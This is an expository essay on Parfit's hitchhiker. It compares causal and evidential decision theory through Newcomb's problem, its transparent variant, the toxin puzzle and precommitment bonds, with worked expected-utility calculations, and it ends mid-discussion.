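# Parfit's Hitchhiker: Why Causal and Evidential Decision Theory Both Refuse to Pay

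## The stranded traveller and the two theories of choice

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. A traveller is stuck in a desert. A driver comes by who would take them to safety for a payment, but the traveller can pay only after the ride, when the driver will have no way to collect. The driver can tell, at least most of the time, whether a promise to pay is sincere. A traveller who would keep the money once safe will therefore probably be left in the desert, although they would have been far better off paying for the ride. The case was first used in a different argument, but philosophers now use it mainly to examine two rival accounts of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT).

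### Parfit's original case

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a traveller whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The traveller stops the only other driver nearby, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a rescue. The traveller has nothing to give on the spot, so promises to pay at home.

The bargain fails because the traveller is transparent, in Parfit's sense, and never self-denying. A transparent person cannot deceive others, because a blush or a tone of voice always gives them away. A person who is never self-denying never does what they believe will be worse for themselves. The traveller knows in the desert that handing over the reward once home would be worse for them, so they know they will break the promise. The driver can see this too and leaves. A trustworthy traveller, disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them, would have got home.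 Parfit adds that the traveller cannot escape by deciding to keep the promise, since nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do.

Parfit's target was the Self-interest Theory (S). According to S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that their life go as well as possible for them. It follows that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves, and that it is irrational for them to do what they believe will be worse for them. S also holds that the supremely rational disposition is to be never self-denying. The traveller in the desert has this disposition and is worse off because of it.

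Parfit calls a theory with this problem "indirectly individually self-defeating", meaning that a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve those aims less well. Parfit is interested in cases where the person never misjudges the odds and still does worse because of their disposition. A thief who steals whenever they expect to get away with it, and often ends up in prison, is not such a case, because the thief has misjudged the odds, which is the thief's error and not a flaw in S.

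Parfit's first such case is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. She could avoid the collapses only by caring much less about her books, but then the work would bore her, which would be worse. This example depends on hedonism, the view that what is best for someone is whatever gives them most happiness. A reader who thinks a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled can reply that the overwork is good for Kate because it makes her books slightly better. Parfit includes the desert case to meet this objection, since it requires no particular theory of what makes a life go well, only the assumption that being stranded is worse than paying a reward.

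Parfit denies that this makes S fail by its own standard. S gives each person the aim that their life go well, but not the further aim of being rational or having the supremely rational disposition. If the traveller would do better by being trustworthy, and can become so, S implies that they should, and that it would be irrational to stay as they are. Parfit compares a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the death is no objection to the advice.

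That defence is simplest for people who are able to change. Some people might be unable to act in a way they believe is irrational, so they could become trustworthy only by coming to believe a different theory of rationality. Parfit holds that, according to S, these people should acquire that belief if they can. It is odd that S can imply that people should make themselves disposed to do what S classes as irrational, but this does not make S self-refuting.

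CDT and EDT play no part in this argument. Under S, a person facing a risky choice should choose the act with the greatest expected benefit, which Parfit calculates by multiplying each benefit or cost by the chance that the act will produce it. The word "produce" suggests causation, but Parfit does not distinguish there between an act that causes a benefit and an act that is only a sign of one, which is the distinction that divides the two theories. The book's bibliography lists neither the 1969 paper that introduced Newcomb's problem nor the papers that founded CDT a decade or so later.

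### The version with numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) rebuilt the case and gave it its present role in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper that argues for a third theory of choice. In their version, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride into the city if the traveller agrees to visit a cash machine on arrival and hand over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the traveller the equivalent of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the traveller should pay after reaching the city.

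Yudkowsky and Soares's version differs considerably from Parfit's. Parfit never calls the traveller a hitchhiker, leaves the size of the reward open and does not say that the traveller will die. In his story the traveller's face always gives away a lie, whereas in the later version the driver is skilled at detecting lies and is wrong one time in a hundred. Parfit gives the traveller a character trait, while the later traveller follows whichever theory of rational choice is being examined. The biggest difference is that Parfit asked whether it would be worse for someone to have a certain disposition, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask what the traveller should do once out of the desert.

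Another retelling, *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, lowers the price to $100 and casts the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading fleeting facial expressions. It also makes both parties perfectly selfish, which matters because a kind driver might well rescue a dying person who didn't intend to pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for utility, meaning how much the traveller values an outcome, all things considered. Taking a free rescue as the zero point, the three outcomes are:

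| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Rescued, does not pay | 0 |
| Rescued, pays | −1,000 |
| Left behind | −1,000,000 |

The exact sizes matter less than the order. Paying costs something, and staying in the desert costs enormously more.

### Expected utility and the two rules

Under both theories, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty is choosing the right probabilities.

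A student in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass an exam or fail it, so they had better not study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities in a similar example. Passing is worth 1 with study and 5 without; failing is worth −8 with study and −2 without. Not studying has the higher utility whether the student passes or fails. But the student is 90% confident of passing if they study and only 20% confident if they do not. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Calculating an act's expected utility requires the probability of each outcome *if* one does that act.

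EDT and CDT are two readings of that "if". Here *a* is an act, *o* is an outcome, U(*o*) is its utility, and *e* is the evidence the person already has. Σ means the sum over all outcomes.

EDT: choose the act with the highest Σ P(*o* | *a*, *e*) × U(*o*)

CDT: choose the act with the highest Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *e*) × U(*o*)

EDT is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything one already knows. CDT is the view that one should choose the act whose expected effects are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

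The vertical bar in the first rule stands for conditioning, which means treating an act as something the agent has just learned. We discard every possibility in which the agent does something else and scale up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. In symbols, P(*o* | *a*) is P(*o* and *a*) divided by P(*a*). The act then counts as evidence about everything connected with it, including its causes.

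The "do" in the second rule is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes interventions with a set of equations, one for each variable, each giving the causes that determine that variable's value. To intervene on an act, one deletes the act's equation, sets its value by hand and leaves every other equation alone. This can change the act's effects, but the probabilities of its causes stay the same.

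Ordinary language has a similar pair of suppositions, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates with the German nuclear programme of the Second World War. If Germany *did* have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have prevented their use, perhaps sabotage, since none went off. If Germany *had* acquired them, Hitler would probably have used them. The first supposition works like conditioning, in which one adds a fact to what one knows and reasons in every direction, including backwards. The second works like intervention, in which one changes one thing and follows its consequences forward.

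The smoking lesion is a standard example in which conditioning and intervention give different results. Suppose, as tobacco companies suggested in the 1950s, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a genetic condition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In Sjölander's terms, conditioning compares people who smoke with people who do not, while intervention compares a world where everyone smokes with a world where nobody does. Cancer rates differ in the first comparison but not in the second, because making people smoke does not give them the gene.

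The textbook's figures show how much this matters for a choice. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, neither smoking nor cancer is worth 0, smoking with cancer is worth −9, and cancer without smoking is worth −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Under the evidential rule, smoking has an expected value of −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and abstaining has one of −10 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = −2, so one should abstain. Under the causal rule, the probability of cancer is the same number *p* whether or not one smokes. The expected value is then 1 − 10*p* for smoking and −10*p* for abstaining, so smoking is better by 1 whatever *p* is.

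Many people count this against EDT, but its defenders reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the gene works by producing a craving, a person who feels the craving already has evidence of the gene, and lighting the cigarette adds none. Once *e* includes the craving, cancer is equally probable given smoking and given not smoking, so EDT permits smoking too. The reply may not cover every such case, but it shows that what an act is evidence for depends on what the person already knows.

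Some causal decision theorists use Pearl's methods. Others use the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen", or hypotheses about how the things a person cares about depend on their acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

### Newcomb's problem

The most famous disagreement between the two rules is older than both the desert case and the name "causal decision theory". It concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already guessed which they will do, and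 put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that they would take that box alone. Nozick made the prediction "almost certainly" correct but gave no percentage, while Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For a follower of EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. Its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is equally strong evidence that the box is empty, and comes to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the evidentialist takes one box. (In one place Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum. That is a slip, and the right figure appears later in the same paper.)

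A follower of CDT reasons that the box is already full or empty and that nothing they do now can change that. Let *p* be their probability that it is full. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so they don't need to work out what *p* is.

This clash occurs even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that with these sums the evidential rule favours one box whenever the accuracy is above 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss, while the causal rule favours two boxes at any accuracy.

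People who take one box can point out that they nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Defenders of two boxes answer that the rich one-boxers owe their money to what the predictor had put in front of them, and that each could have had $1,000 more by taking both. They add that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box would advise taking both, whether it was full or empty. Neal, who favours taking both boxes in every version of the problem that could be carried out with present-day methods, observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus.

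Neal is also unusually careful about what "99% accurate" has to mean. The figure must hold for people who take one box and for people who take two. It must also still hold for the chooser in the light of everything that the chooser knows. Neal discusses a story by other philosophers in which an oracle asks a contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can therefore work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. The oracle's record with the general public no longer gives her the probabilities she needs, and the sums above do not apply to her. (A variant with two transparent boxes lets the chooser simply see what the predictor did.)

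The driver in the desert resembles Newcomb's predictor. Each predicts whether someone will later give up a thousand, and provides something worth a million if they predict that the person will. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT gives up the thousand and a follower of CDT does not. Do they also disagree at the cash machine, where the traveller already knows that the driver has brought them to the city?

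## Why neither theory pays after the rescue

At the cash machine the disagreement disappears. Followers of CDT and followers of EDT both keep the money, though for different reasons.

### The choice in town

A traveller who follows CDT reasons that the rescue has already happened, so the choice to pay or refuse cannot affect it. Paying leads to a utility of −1,000 and refusing to a utility of 0, so the traveller refuses.

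*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models the case with a causal graph much like the one for Newcomb's problem, except that the prediction may influence whether the traveller pays. Being in the city tells the traveller what the driver predicted, and they might, for instance, pay out of relief. The payment has no effect on the prediction, so intervening on the payment changes only the traveller's bank balance.

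In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT gives up the thousand because doing so is evidence that the opaque box is full. Paying the driver would similarly be evidence of a rescue if the traveller didn't already know about it. But they do know, and EDT requires them to use everything they know. The probability that the driver rescued them is 1 whether they pay or refuse. The expected utility is therefore −1,000 for paying and 0 for refusing, and the driver's 99% accuracy doesn't affect either figure. If the traveller imagines refusing, they conclude that the driver has made a rare mistake, not that they are still in the desert. The tickle defence of smoking works in a similar way.

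All this assumes that the figures of 0 and −1,000 include everything the traveller cares about. Many people would feel guilty about cheating someone who had saved their life, or would worry about their reputation. If that would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,500, refusing has a utility of −1,500 and both theories recommend paying. The driver can foresee this, so such a traveller probably gets home. This is no objection to either theory, because both take a person's utilities as given. The problem would return if the driver asked for $2,000, since paying would again be worse for the traveller than refusing.

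### Back in the desert

Now suppose the traveller thinks ahead while still in the desert. If they know which theory they follow and can do the sums above, they know they will refuse to pay. Saying "I will pay" would then be a lie, and the driver is very good at spotting lies.

This step assumes, as Yudkowsky and Soares state, that the traveller is clever enough to know what they would do on arrival. Without that assumption, detecting lies is not the same as predicting payment. A less reflective follower of CDT might sincerely believe they would pay, and a driver who could only detect lies would take them to the city and not be paid.

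Let us assume, then, that the driver correctly predicts 99% of the travellers who would pay in town and 99% of those who would refuse. Their expected utilities in the desert are:

Would pay: 0.99 × −1,000 + 0.01 × −1,000,000 = −10,990

Would refuse: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × −1,000,000 = −990,000

Payers would still do better than refusers if the driver were much less accurate. If the driver's accuracy is *q*, a payer expects −1,000*q* − 1,000,000(1 − *q*) and a refuser expects −1,000,000*q*. Payers do better when *q* exceeds 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%. The threshold in Newcomb's problem was slightly higher, at 50.05%, because a person who takes only the opaque box gives up the $1,000 even when that box is empty, while a payer loses the money only after a rescue.

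Treating the driver as equally accurate about both kinds of traveller is a simplification, and the result depends on the driver being able to tell them apart. If a trusting driver rescues everyone who would pay and also 99.95% of those who would not, payers expect −1,000 and refusers expect only −500, so being a payer is no longer an advantage.

These sums compare two kinds of traveller rather than the two acts open to someone in town. By the time the traveller reaches the cash machine, the driver has already made the prediction, and neither theory gives the traveller a reason to return to the figures from the desert. A legally enforceable contract could change the choice in town, but the driver cannot offer one.

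### Newcomb's problem with both boxes visible

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the traveller with someone facing the transparent Newcomb problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). The boxes and sums are the same as before, but both boxes are now transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the chooser, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind.

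The words "on seeing both boxes full" are needed because a predictor that simply had to forecast "one box" or "two boxes" could not be right about everyone. A contrary person might plan to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty, which would make either forecast wrong.

The main idea is older than 2006. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* says that a version of it appears in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper, one of the first statements of CDT. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes the passage from a 1981 reprint. In that version the box is opaque, but the subject takes out its contents and learns what they are before deciding about the thousand dollars, and so knows the prediction before choosing. Greene also warns that the word "transparent" can cause confusion, because Parfit and some other philosophers apply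 it to a person whose choices others can predict.

A chooser who sees that both boxes are full can get $1,001,000 by taking both or $1,000,000 by taking one. Both theories recommend taking both. Seeing the money raises the probability that the second box is full to 1, but this doesn't change CDT's recommendation, because taking both was better by $1,000 whatever that probability was.

For a follower of EDT, making the second box transparent reverses the answer. Taking one box was evidence of the million only while the second box was opaque. Once the chooser can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 whichever act they choose, so they take both boxes for the extra $1,000. If they see an empty box instead, they choose between $1,000 and nothing, and again take both. The predictor can foresee this, so followers of both theories will nearly always find the second box empty. Greene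 concludes that both tend to end up poor in a world of such problems.

Someone who takes one box in the ordinary problem need not switch to two when the boxes are transparent, because they may not be reasoning as EDT recommends. When the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he found that few of the one-boxers in his class were reasoning that way. Many agreed after some discussion that their argument also supported taking one box when both were visible.

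### How close the match is

Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 in the transparent problem "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. One way to check this is to subtract $1,001,000 from every payoff in that problem, which cannot change which act is better.

| Transparent Newcomb problem | Payoff | Less $1,001,000 | Traveller's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box, takes both | $1,001,000 | 0 | Rescued, does not pay |
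| Full box, leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | −1,000 | Rescued, pays |
| Empty box, takes both | $1,000 | −1,000,000 | Left behind |
| Empty box, leaves the $1,000 | $0 | −1,001,000 | No counterpart |

The first three rows match. The fourth has no counterpart because a person who sees an empty box still has a choice to make, while a traveller left in the desert does not. But anyone following either theory would take the $1,000 beside an empty box, so the fourth outcome never occurs. The two cases are therefore equivalent under CDT and EDT.

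The missing choice affects what a refuser can say in their own defence. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis, who took both boxes, answered taunts from rich one-boxers by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose. Someone looking at an empty box can say the same. The abandoned traveller has the odder complaint that they never got to choose at all. The driver left them because of what they would have done in a city they never reached.

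According to Yudkowsky and Soares, many people think the traveller should pay, but the most common view of the transparent problem is that one should take both boxes. They suggest that framing may explain the difference, since the vivid image in the transparent problem is money left in a box, while in the hitchhiker case it is death in a desert. The traveller who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing do not deserve much trust.

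The moral difference between Parfit's Hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem seems to matter. The traveller made a promise, and the driver gave up time and fuel because of it. The predictor got no promise and gains nothing if the chooser leaves $1,000 in a box. One can therefore consistently think that the traveller owes the driver money and the chooser owes the predictor nothing. The feeling that the traveller ought to pay may be a judgement about promises, so it is weak evidence against CDT or EDT. To test the theories, we have to imagine a traveller for whom keeping the promise is worth less than $1,000, all things considered, and ask whether paying still seems rational.

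### Paying not to look

Since seeing the money changes what a follower of EDT chooses, they may prefer not to see it. Wells describes a problem called Viewcomb, in which the chooser may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of CDT looks, then takes both boxes whatever is there. A follower of EDT knows that they would also take both after looking, so they expect the box to be empty if they look. If they do not look, they will take one box and expect to find a million in it.

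With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, choosing blind is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Looking first is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. The evidentialist would therefore pay up to $799,000 for a blindfold. With a 99% accurate predictor, they would pay up to $979,000.

This conflicts with a well-known result by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1967 that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if the evidence is nearly free. Yudkowsky and Soares find the conflict alarming, because a person who expects a piece of information to mislead them can ignore it. An evidentialist could reply that Good's argument assumes the decision to look is not itself evidence, and that here it is, because looking leads them to take both boxes and is therefore a sign that the box is empty. Wells observes that evidentialists who pay the fee still end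 up richer, on average, than causalists who look for free.

Whether a blindfold helps depends on what the predictor predicts. In Viewcomb, it predicts how many boxes the chooser will actually take. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, it predicts what the chooser would do on seeing two full boxes, and a blindfold doesn't change that. An evidentialist who would take both boxes on seeing them full will probably face an empty box with or without the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an evidentialist would pay for the blindfold, but this claim fits Wells's problem better than their own.

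### When the traveller is unsure of the rescue

The traveller's equivalent of a blindfold is not knowing whether they have reached the city. Suppose they wake with bandaged eyes and a phone they can use to send the driver $1,000. They may be in a city hospital, or the driver may have predicted a refusal and left them in a tent in the desert. The payment will go through in either place, and the driver's prediction was about this choice.

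For a follower of EDT, paying is now evidence of rescue again. Paying costs 1,000 and rescue is worth 1,000,000, so paying is worth it if the probability of rescue is more than 0.001 higher given payment than given refusal. If the driver is 99% accurate and there are no other clues, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so the evidentialist pays.

They go on paying even when the clues are quite strong. Suppose the traveller hears what sounds like city traffic. The sound would have to be nearly 99,000 times as likely in the city as in the desert before the gap between the two probabilities fell to 0.001. Standing in a street in front of a cash machine is easily evidence of that strength, so the usual verdict holds, though it requires near certainty. A follower of CDT refuses in both the tent and the street, because sending the money does not change where they are.

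A different kind of doubt can make a follower of CDT pay. Suppose the driver predicts what the traveller will do by simulating their arrival in town, in such detail that the simulated traveller has the same experiences as a real one. Someone who seems to be standing at a cash machine then can't be sure whether they are the real traveller or the simulated one. Philosophers call this uncertainty about who or where one is *indexical uncertainty*. Dawn Drescher (2022), in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, suggests that this uncertainty may be enough to change what the theories recommend when both boxes are visible.

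Let *s* be the probability that the person is the simulation. If they are the simulation, paying causes the driver to rescue the real traveller, which is worth 1,000,000. If they are the real traveller, paying costs 1,000. A follower of CDT therefore pays if 1,000,000*s* is greater than 1,000(1 − *s*), that is, if *s* is greater than 1/1,001.

This argument assumes that the simulated traveller cares about the real one as much as about themselves and loses nothing by handing over simulated money. It also assumes that the driver always acts on the result of the simulation. The calculation further assumes that the real traveller will keep the $1,000 once rescued. If they will pay too, the rescue is worth 999,000 and the threshold becomes 1 in 1,000. The argument doesn't help a traveller whose driver just reads faces, because that driver runs no simulation that the traveller might be.

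### Acts with no probability, and drivers who are never wrong

EDT cannot evaluate an act that the traveller is certain they will not do, because conditioning on an act involves dividing by its probability, which in this case is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares leave such acts out of consideration. But then, as Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977, an evidentialist's beliefs about what they will do can settle what they do. A traveller who is certain of paying cannot evaluate refusing, so they pay. Their belief was correct, and the driver would probably have rescued them.

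The claim that evidentialists refuse therefore assumes that the traveller gives refusing at least some probability. Even one in a billion is normally enough, since refusing then has a value of 0, which is better than the −1,000 for paying. An exception is a traveller with strange beliefs about *how* they might come to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between $1 and $100 who is almost sure to take the $1. They believe there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit their brain and reverse the choice, in which case they will need a $1,000 check-up. Taking the $100 would be a sign that they had been hit and would leave them $900 worse off, so an evidentialist takes the $1. Likewise, an evidentialist traveller who believed that only a stroke could make them refuse would pay the driver, because refusing would be terrible news about their health. A follower of CDT would still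 refuse, because they ignore what an act is merely a sign of.

The two theories can also disagree if the driver is perfect. Anyone who reaches town then knows that the driver predicted payment and is never wrong, so refusing has a probability of zero. If evidentialists exclude such acts from consideration, paying is their only option. A follower of CDT can still evaluate refusing, because an intervention sets the act directly, and will find that it is better by 1,000. But the driver would have predicted that a traveller who acts on that comparison would refuse, and would have left them in the desert.

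*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* points out that asking how a known refuser should act in town assumes a contradiction, from which anything follows. One repair is to let the driver make rare mistakes. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver picks up every traveller if the number is 1 and predicts perfectly otherwise. A refuser can then reach town, so the question makes sense. But the answer may not apply to the perfect driver, since people may reasonably act differently when they know that a mistake is impossible. Evidentialists, for example, refuse to pay the driver who errs once in 10,000 but pay the one who never errs.

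The other repair is to ask what the traveller's way of deciding would produce given the observation "I am in town", even if that observation could never arise. Similarly, we can ask what a calculator would display for a sum that nobody will ever type in. The question has an answer even for a traveller who would refuse to pay, and a perfect driver has to answer it in the desert. But it is about how a person is disposed to decide, no longer about which act is best for someone standing at a cash machine. Parfit, whose transparent traveller always gives themselves away, needed neither repair because he asked only whether being never self-denying was worse for the traveller.

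## Intending to pay and binding oneself to pay

The traveller seems able to solve the problem by deciding in the desert to pay. The decision itself would cost nothing, and the driver would see that it was sincere and take the traveller home.

### Deciding to do what one will not do

Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do, and his traveller knows that they will not pay. A traveller who decides to pay must believe that they will sometimes be self-denying, and Parfit assumes that they would believe this only if it were true. So a traveller who can decide to pay is not the person in his story, who is never self-denying.

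Other philosophers treat a similar principle as a rule of rationality. *Requirements of intention in light of belief* (Núñez, 2019) lists a norm against intending to do what you believe you will not do among the supposed norms of practical reason. People can break norms, so perhaps the traveller could irrationally intend to pay while expecting to refuse. But a driver who can read faces would also notice the expectation, and would have little reason to trust the intention.

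Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that knowing what one will do usually doesn't prevent one from deciding to do it. A person predicts an act by looking at evidence about whether they will do it, but decides on it by looking at what counts for and against doing it. Someone may be certain that they will adopt a child, because a friend who knows them well is sure of it, and still have the decision to make. Trouble arises when what a person predicts they will do differs from what they would have themselves do, as with Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this literature, who thinks he should write a review but knows that he won't.

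If Hieronymi is right, the traveller's forecast alone doesn't explain why they cannot decide to pay. Procrastinate could prove his forecast wrong by doing what he already thinks he should do. The traveller, however, expects to do what they will have most reason to do at the cash machine, not to be weak-willed. When they ask in the desert whether to pay in town, they find only the reasons they will find in town, and those favour refusing.

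Some philosophers, including Spohn and Isaac Levi, hold that a person who is deliberating cannot rationally assign probabilities to what they will do. If they are right, the traveller cannot rely on a forecast of their own choice while still deciding whether to pay. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the main arguments for this view, while Liu and Price (2018), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, think the dispute is largely about terminology. The traveller is no better off whichever side is right, because the driver isn't deliberating about the payment and can predict it, and the traveller's deliberation will still end in a refusal.

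Real people may not know themselves as well as Parfit's traveller does. The economists Chad Kendall and Anujit Chakraborty gave people a dollar and asked how much to leave in a risky investment. The participants knew they would make a further choice after seeing how the investment performed. Most failed to predict their later choices and plan for them, according to the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026). The choice at the cash machine is simpler than the one in the experiment, but some travellers might still wrongly expect to pay. They could then sincerely decide to pay, and Parfit's reply would not apply to them.

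### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which someone is paid for an intention alone. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning, hours before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and you are free to change your mind.

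A person who plans to form the intention tonight and change their mind tomorrow does not intend to drink the toxin. At most, they intend to have the intention. Kavka also forbids you to hire a hypnotist, arrange to forget the details, or sign a contract that gives your savings to a political party you hate if you fail to drink. Nor can you treat drinking as evidence that you won, because you are the first person to receive the offer or, in an alternative version, because past winners drank less often than past losers.

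You would happily be ill for a day to earn $1 million, so fear of the toxin isn't the obstacle. Kavka explains that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act itself, and not a command that one can give oneself at will. The $1 million is a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it, and the illness is a good reason not to. Kavka compares intention with belief, since reasons for acting limit what we can intend just as evidence limits what we can believe.

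This explains the traveller's difficulty without relying on a forecast. They have a very strong reason to intend to pay, but they would gain nothing by paying once they are in town.

Three experiments reported in *Toxic intentions* (2024) count against the idea that this limit is part of our ordinary concept of intention. The results suggest that people regard intentions as no less voluntary than decisions. This weakens any appeal to common sense on Kavka's behalf, but it doesn't show that anyone could pass the brain scan. If intentions are only as voluntary as decisions, Parfit can still say that the traveller cannot decide to pay.

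### Could drinking the toxin be rational?

One response accepts that nobody can intend to do what they believe is irrational, but denies that drinking the toxin is irrational. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the underlying principle that if it is rational to intend to do something in circumstances one expects, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise. The intention to drink is rational because it earns $1 million, and the circumstances that afternoon are as expected, so drinking is rational too. The philosopher David Gauthier defends drinking on related grounds. By the same reasoning, the traveller should pay, since the intention to pay saved their life and the circumstances in the city are as they expected.

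Levy rejects this solution. The money made the intention rational, but drinking the toxin does nothing to earn the money. To the objection that the intention was a promise to oneself, and that promises should be kept, Levy answers that a promise made purely for one's own profit creates no moral duty. The promise was meant to serve one's interests, and by the afternoon leaving the toxin alone serves them better. The traveller made their promise to someone else, but CDT and EDT still recommend paying only if the traveller values keeping it at more than $1,000.

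One can also question whether the intention was rational. Kavka points out that we judge intentions in two ways, by their effects and by whether the intended act is rational, and that these usually agree. The argument for drinking judges the intention by its effects. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor draws the opposite lesson, that it is irrational to intend to do what you know will be irrational. If so, the principle never applies to the toxin, because we would first have to show that drinking it was rational.

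### Reading sincerity and predicting payment

How closely the traveller's case resembles the toxin puzzle depends on what the driver detects. Yudkowsky and Soares first describe a driver who detects lies, but when they compare the case with the transparent Newcomb problem, the driver predicts whether the traveller will pay.

| Case | What the other party detects | Can one get the benefit without the later act? | Are outside incentives allowed? |
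|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle | An intention to drink | Yes, by changing one's mind | No |
| Driver who reads sincerity | A sincere intention to pay | Yes, by changing one's mind | Yes, if available |
| Driver who predicts payment | Whether the traveller will pay | Only if the driver is wrong | Yes, if available |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | Whether the chooser will leave the $1,000 | Only if the predictor is wrong | Yes, if available before the prediction |

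Suppose a hypnotist could give the traveller a sincere intention to pay that would vanish when they reached the city. A driver who checks only whether the traveller is sincere now would rescue them and get nothing, while a driver who predicts payment would foresee the change of mind and leave them behind. Suppose instead that the traveller's bank will automatically send the driver $1,000 when the traveller arrives, whatever the traveller wants. The driver who predicts payment would then rescue them. Kavka's billionaire, however, would not pay for a similar arrangement in which a machine forced the toxin down someone's throat, because that person would know they were going to swallow it without intending to drink it.

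Burgess (2012) observes in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* that, in both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

### What a bond is worth

Kavka's billionaire bans outside incentives because they would make the puzzle easy, but the driver has no reason to. A precommitment is a step that removes a later option or makes it less attractive, as when Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

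Suppose the traveller can sign a contract under which they lose $1,500 if they reach the city and do not pay the driver. Like guilt of the same size, the penalty makes followers of either theory pay. Any penalty above $1,000 would work, and a larger one costs the traveller no more, because they will never incur it.

If the driver is 99% accurate, a traveller who knows that they would otherwise refuse to pay should be willing to spend up to $979,010 on a bond. This is the difference between a payer's expected utility in the desert (−10,990) and a refuser's (−990,000). It assumes that the traveller pays for the bond immediately and that the driver judges bonded travellers just as accurately. If the seller could enforce a fee due only after a rescue, the traveller would agree to as much as $988,899, because they would owe nothing in the 1% of cases where the driver leaves them behind.

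The value of a bond also depends on when someone offers it. The verdicts for three different times follow from the definitions of CDT and EDT.

If the traveller can sign the bond before the driver reads them, both theories recommend signing. CDT recommends it because the bond causes the traveller to become someone who will pay, which in turn causes the driver to predict payment. EDT recommends it because signing is excellent evidence that the driver will rescue the traveller.

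Suppose the driver has read the traveller and made a decision but will not announce it until morning, and a lawyer offers the traveller a free bond during the night. A follower of CDT declines, because signing can no longer affect the driver's decision and will cost them $1,000 if that decision was to rescue them. If *r* is the probability that it was, the expected loss from signing is $1,000*r*.

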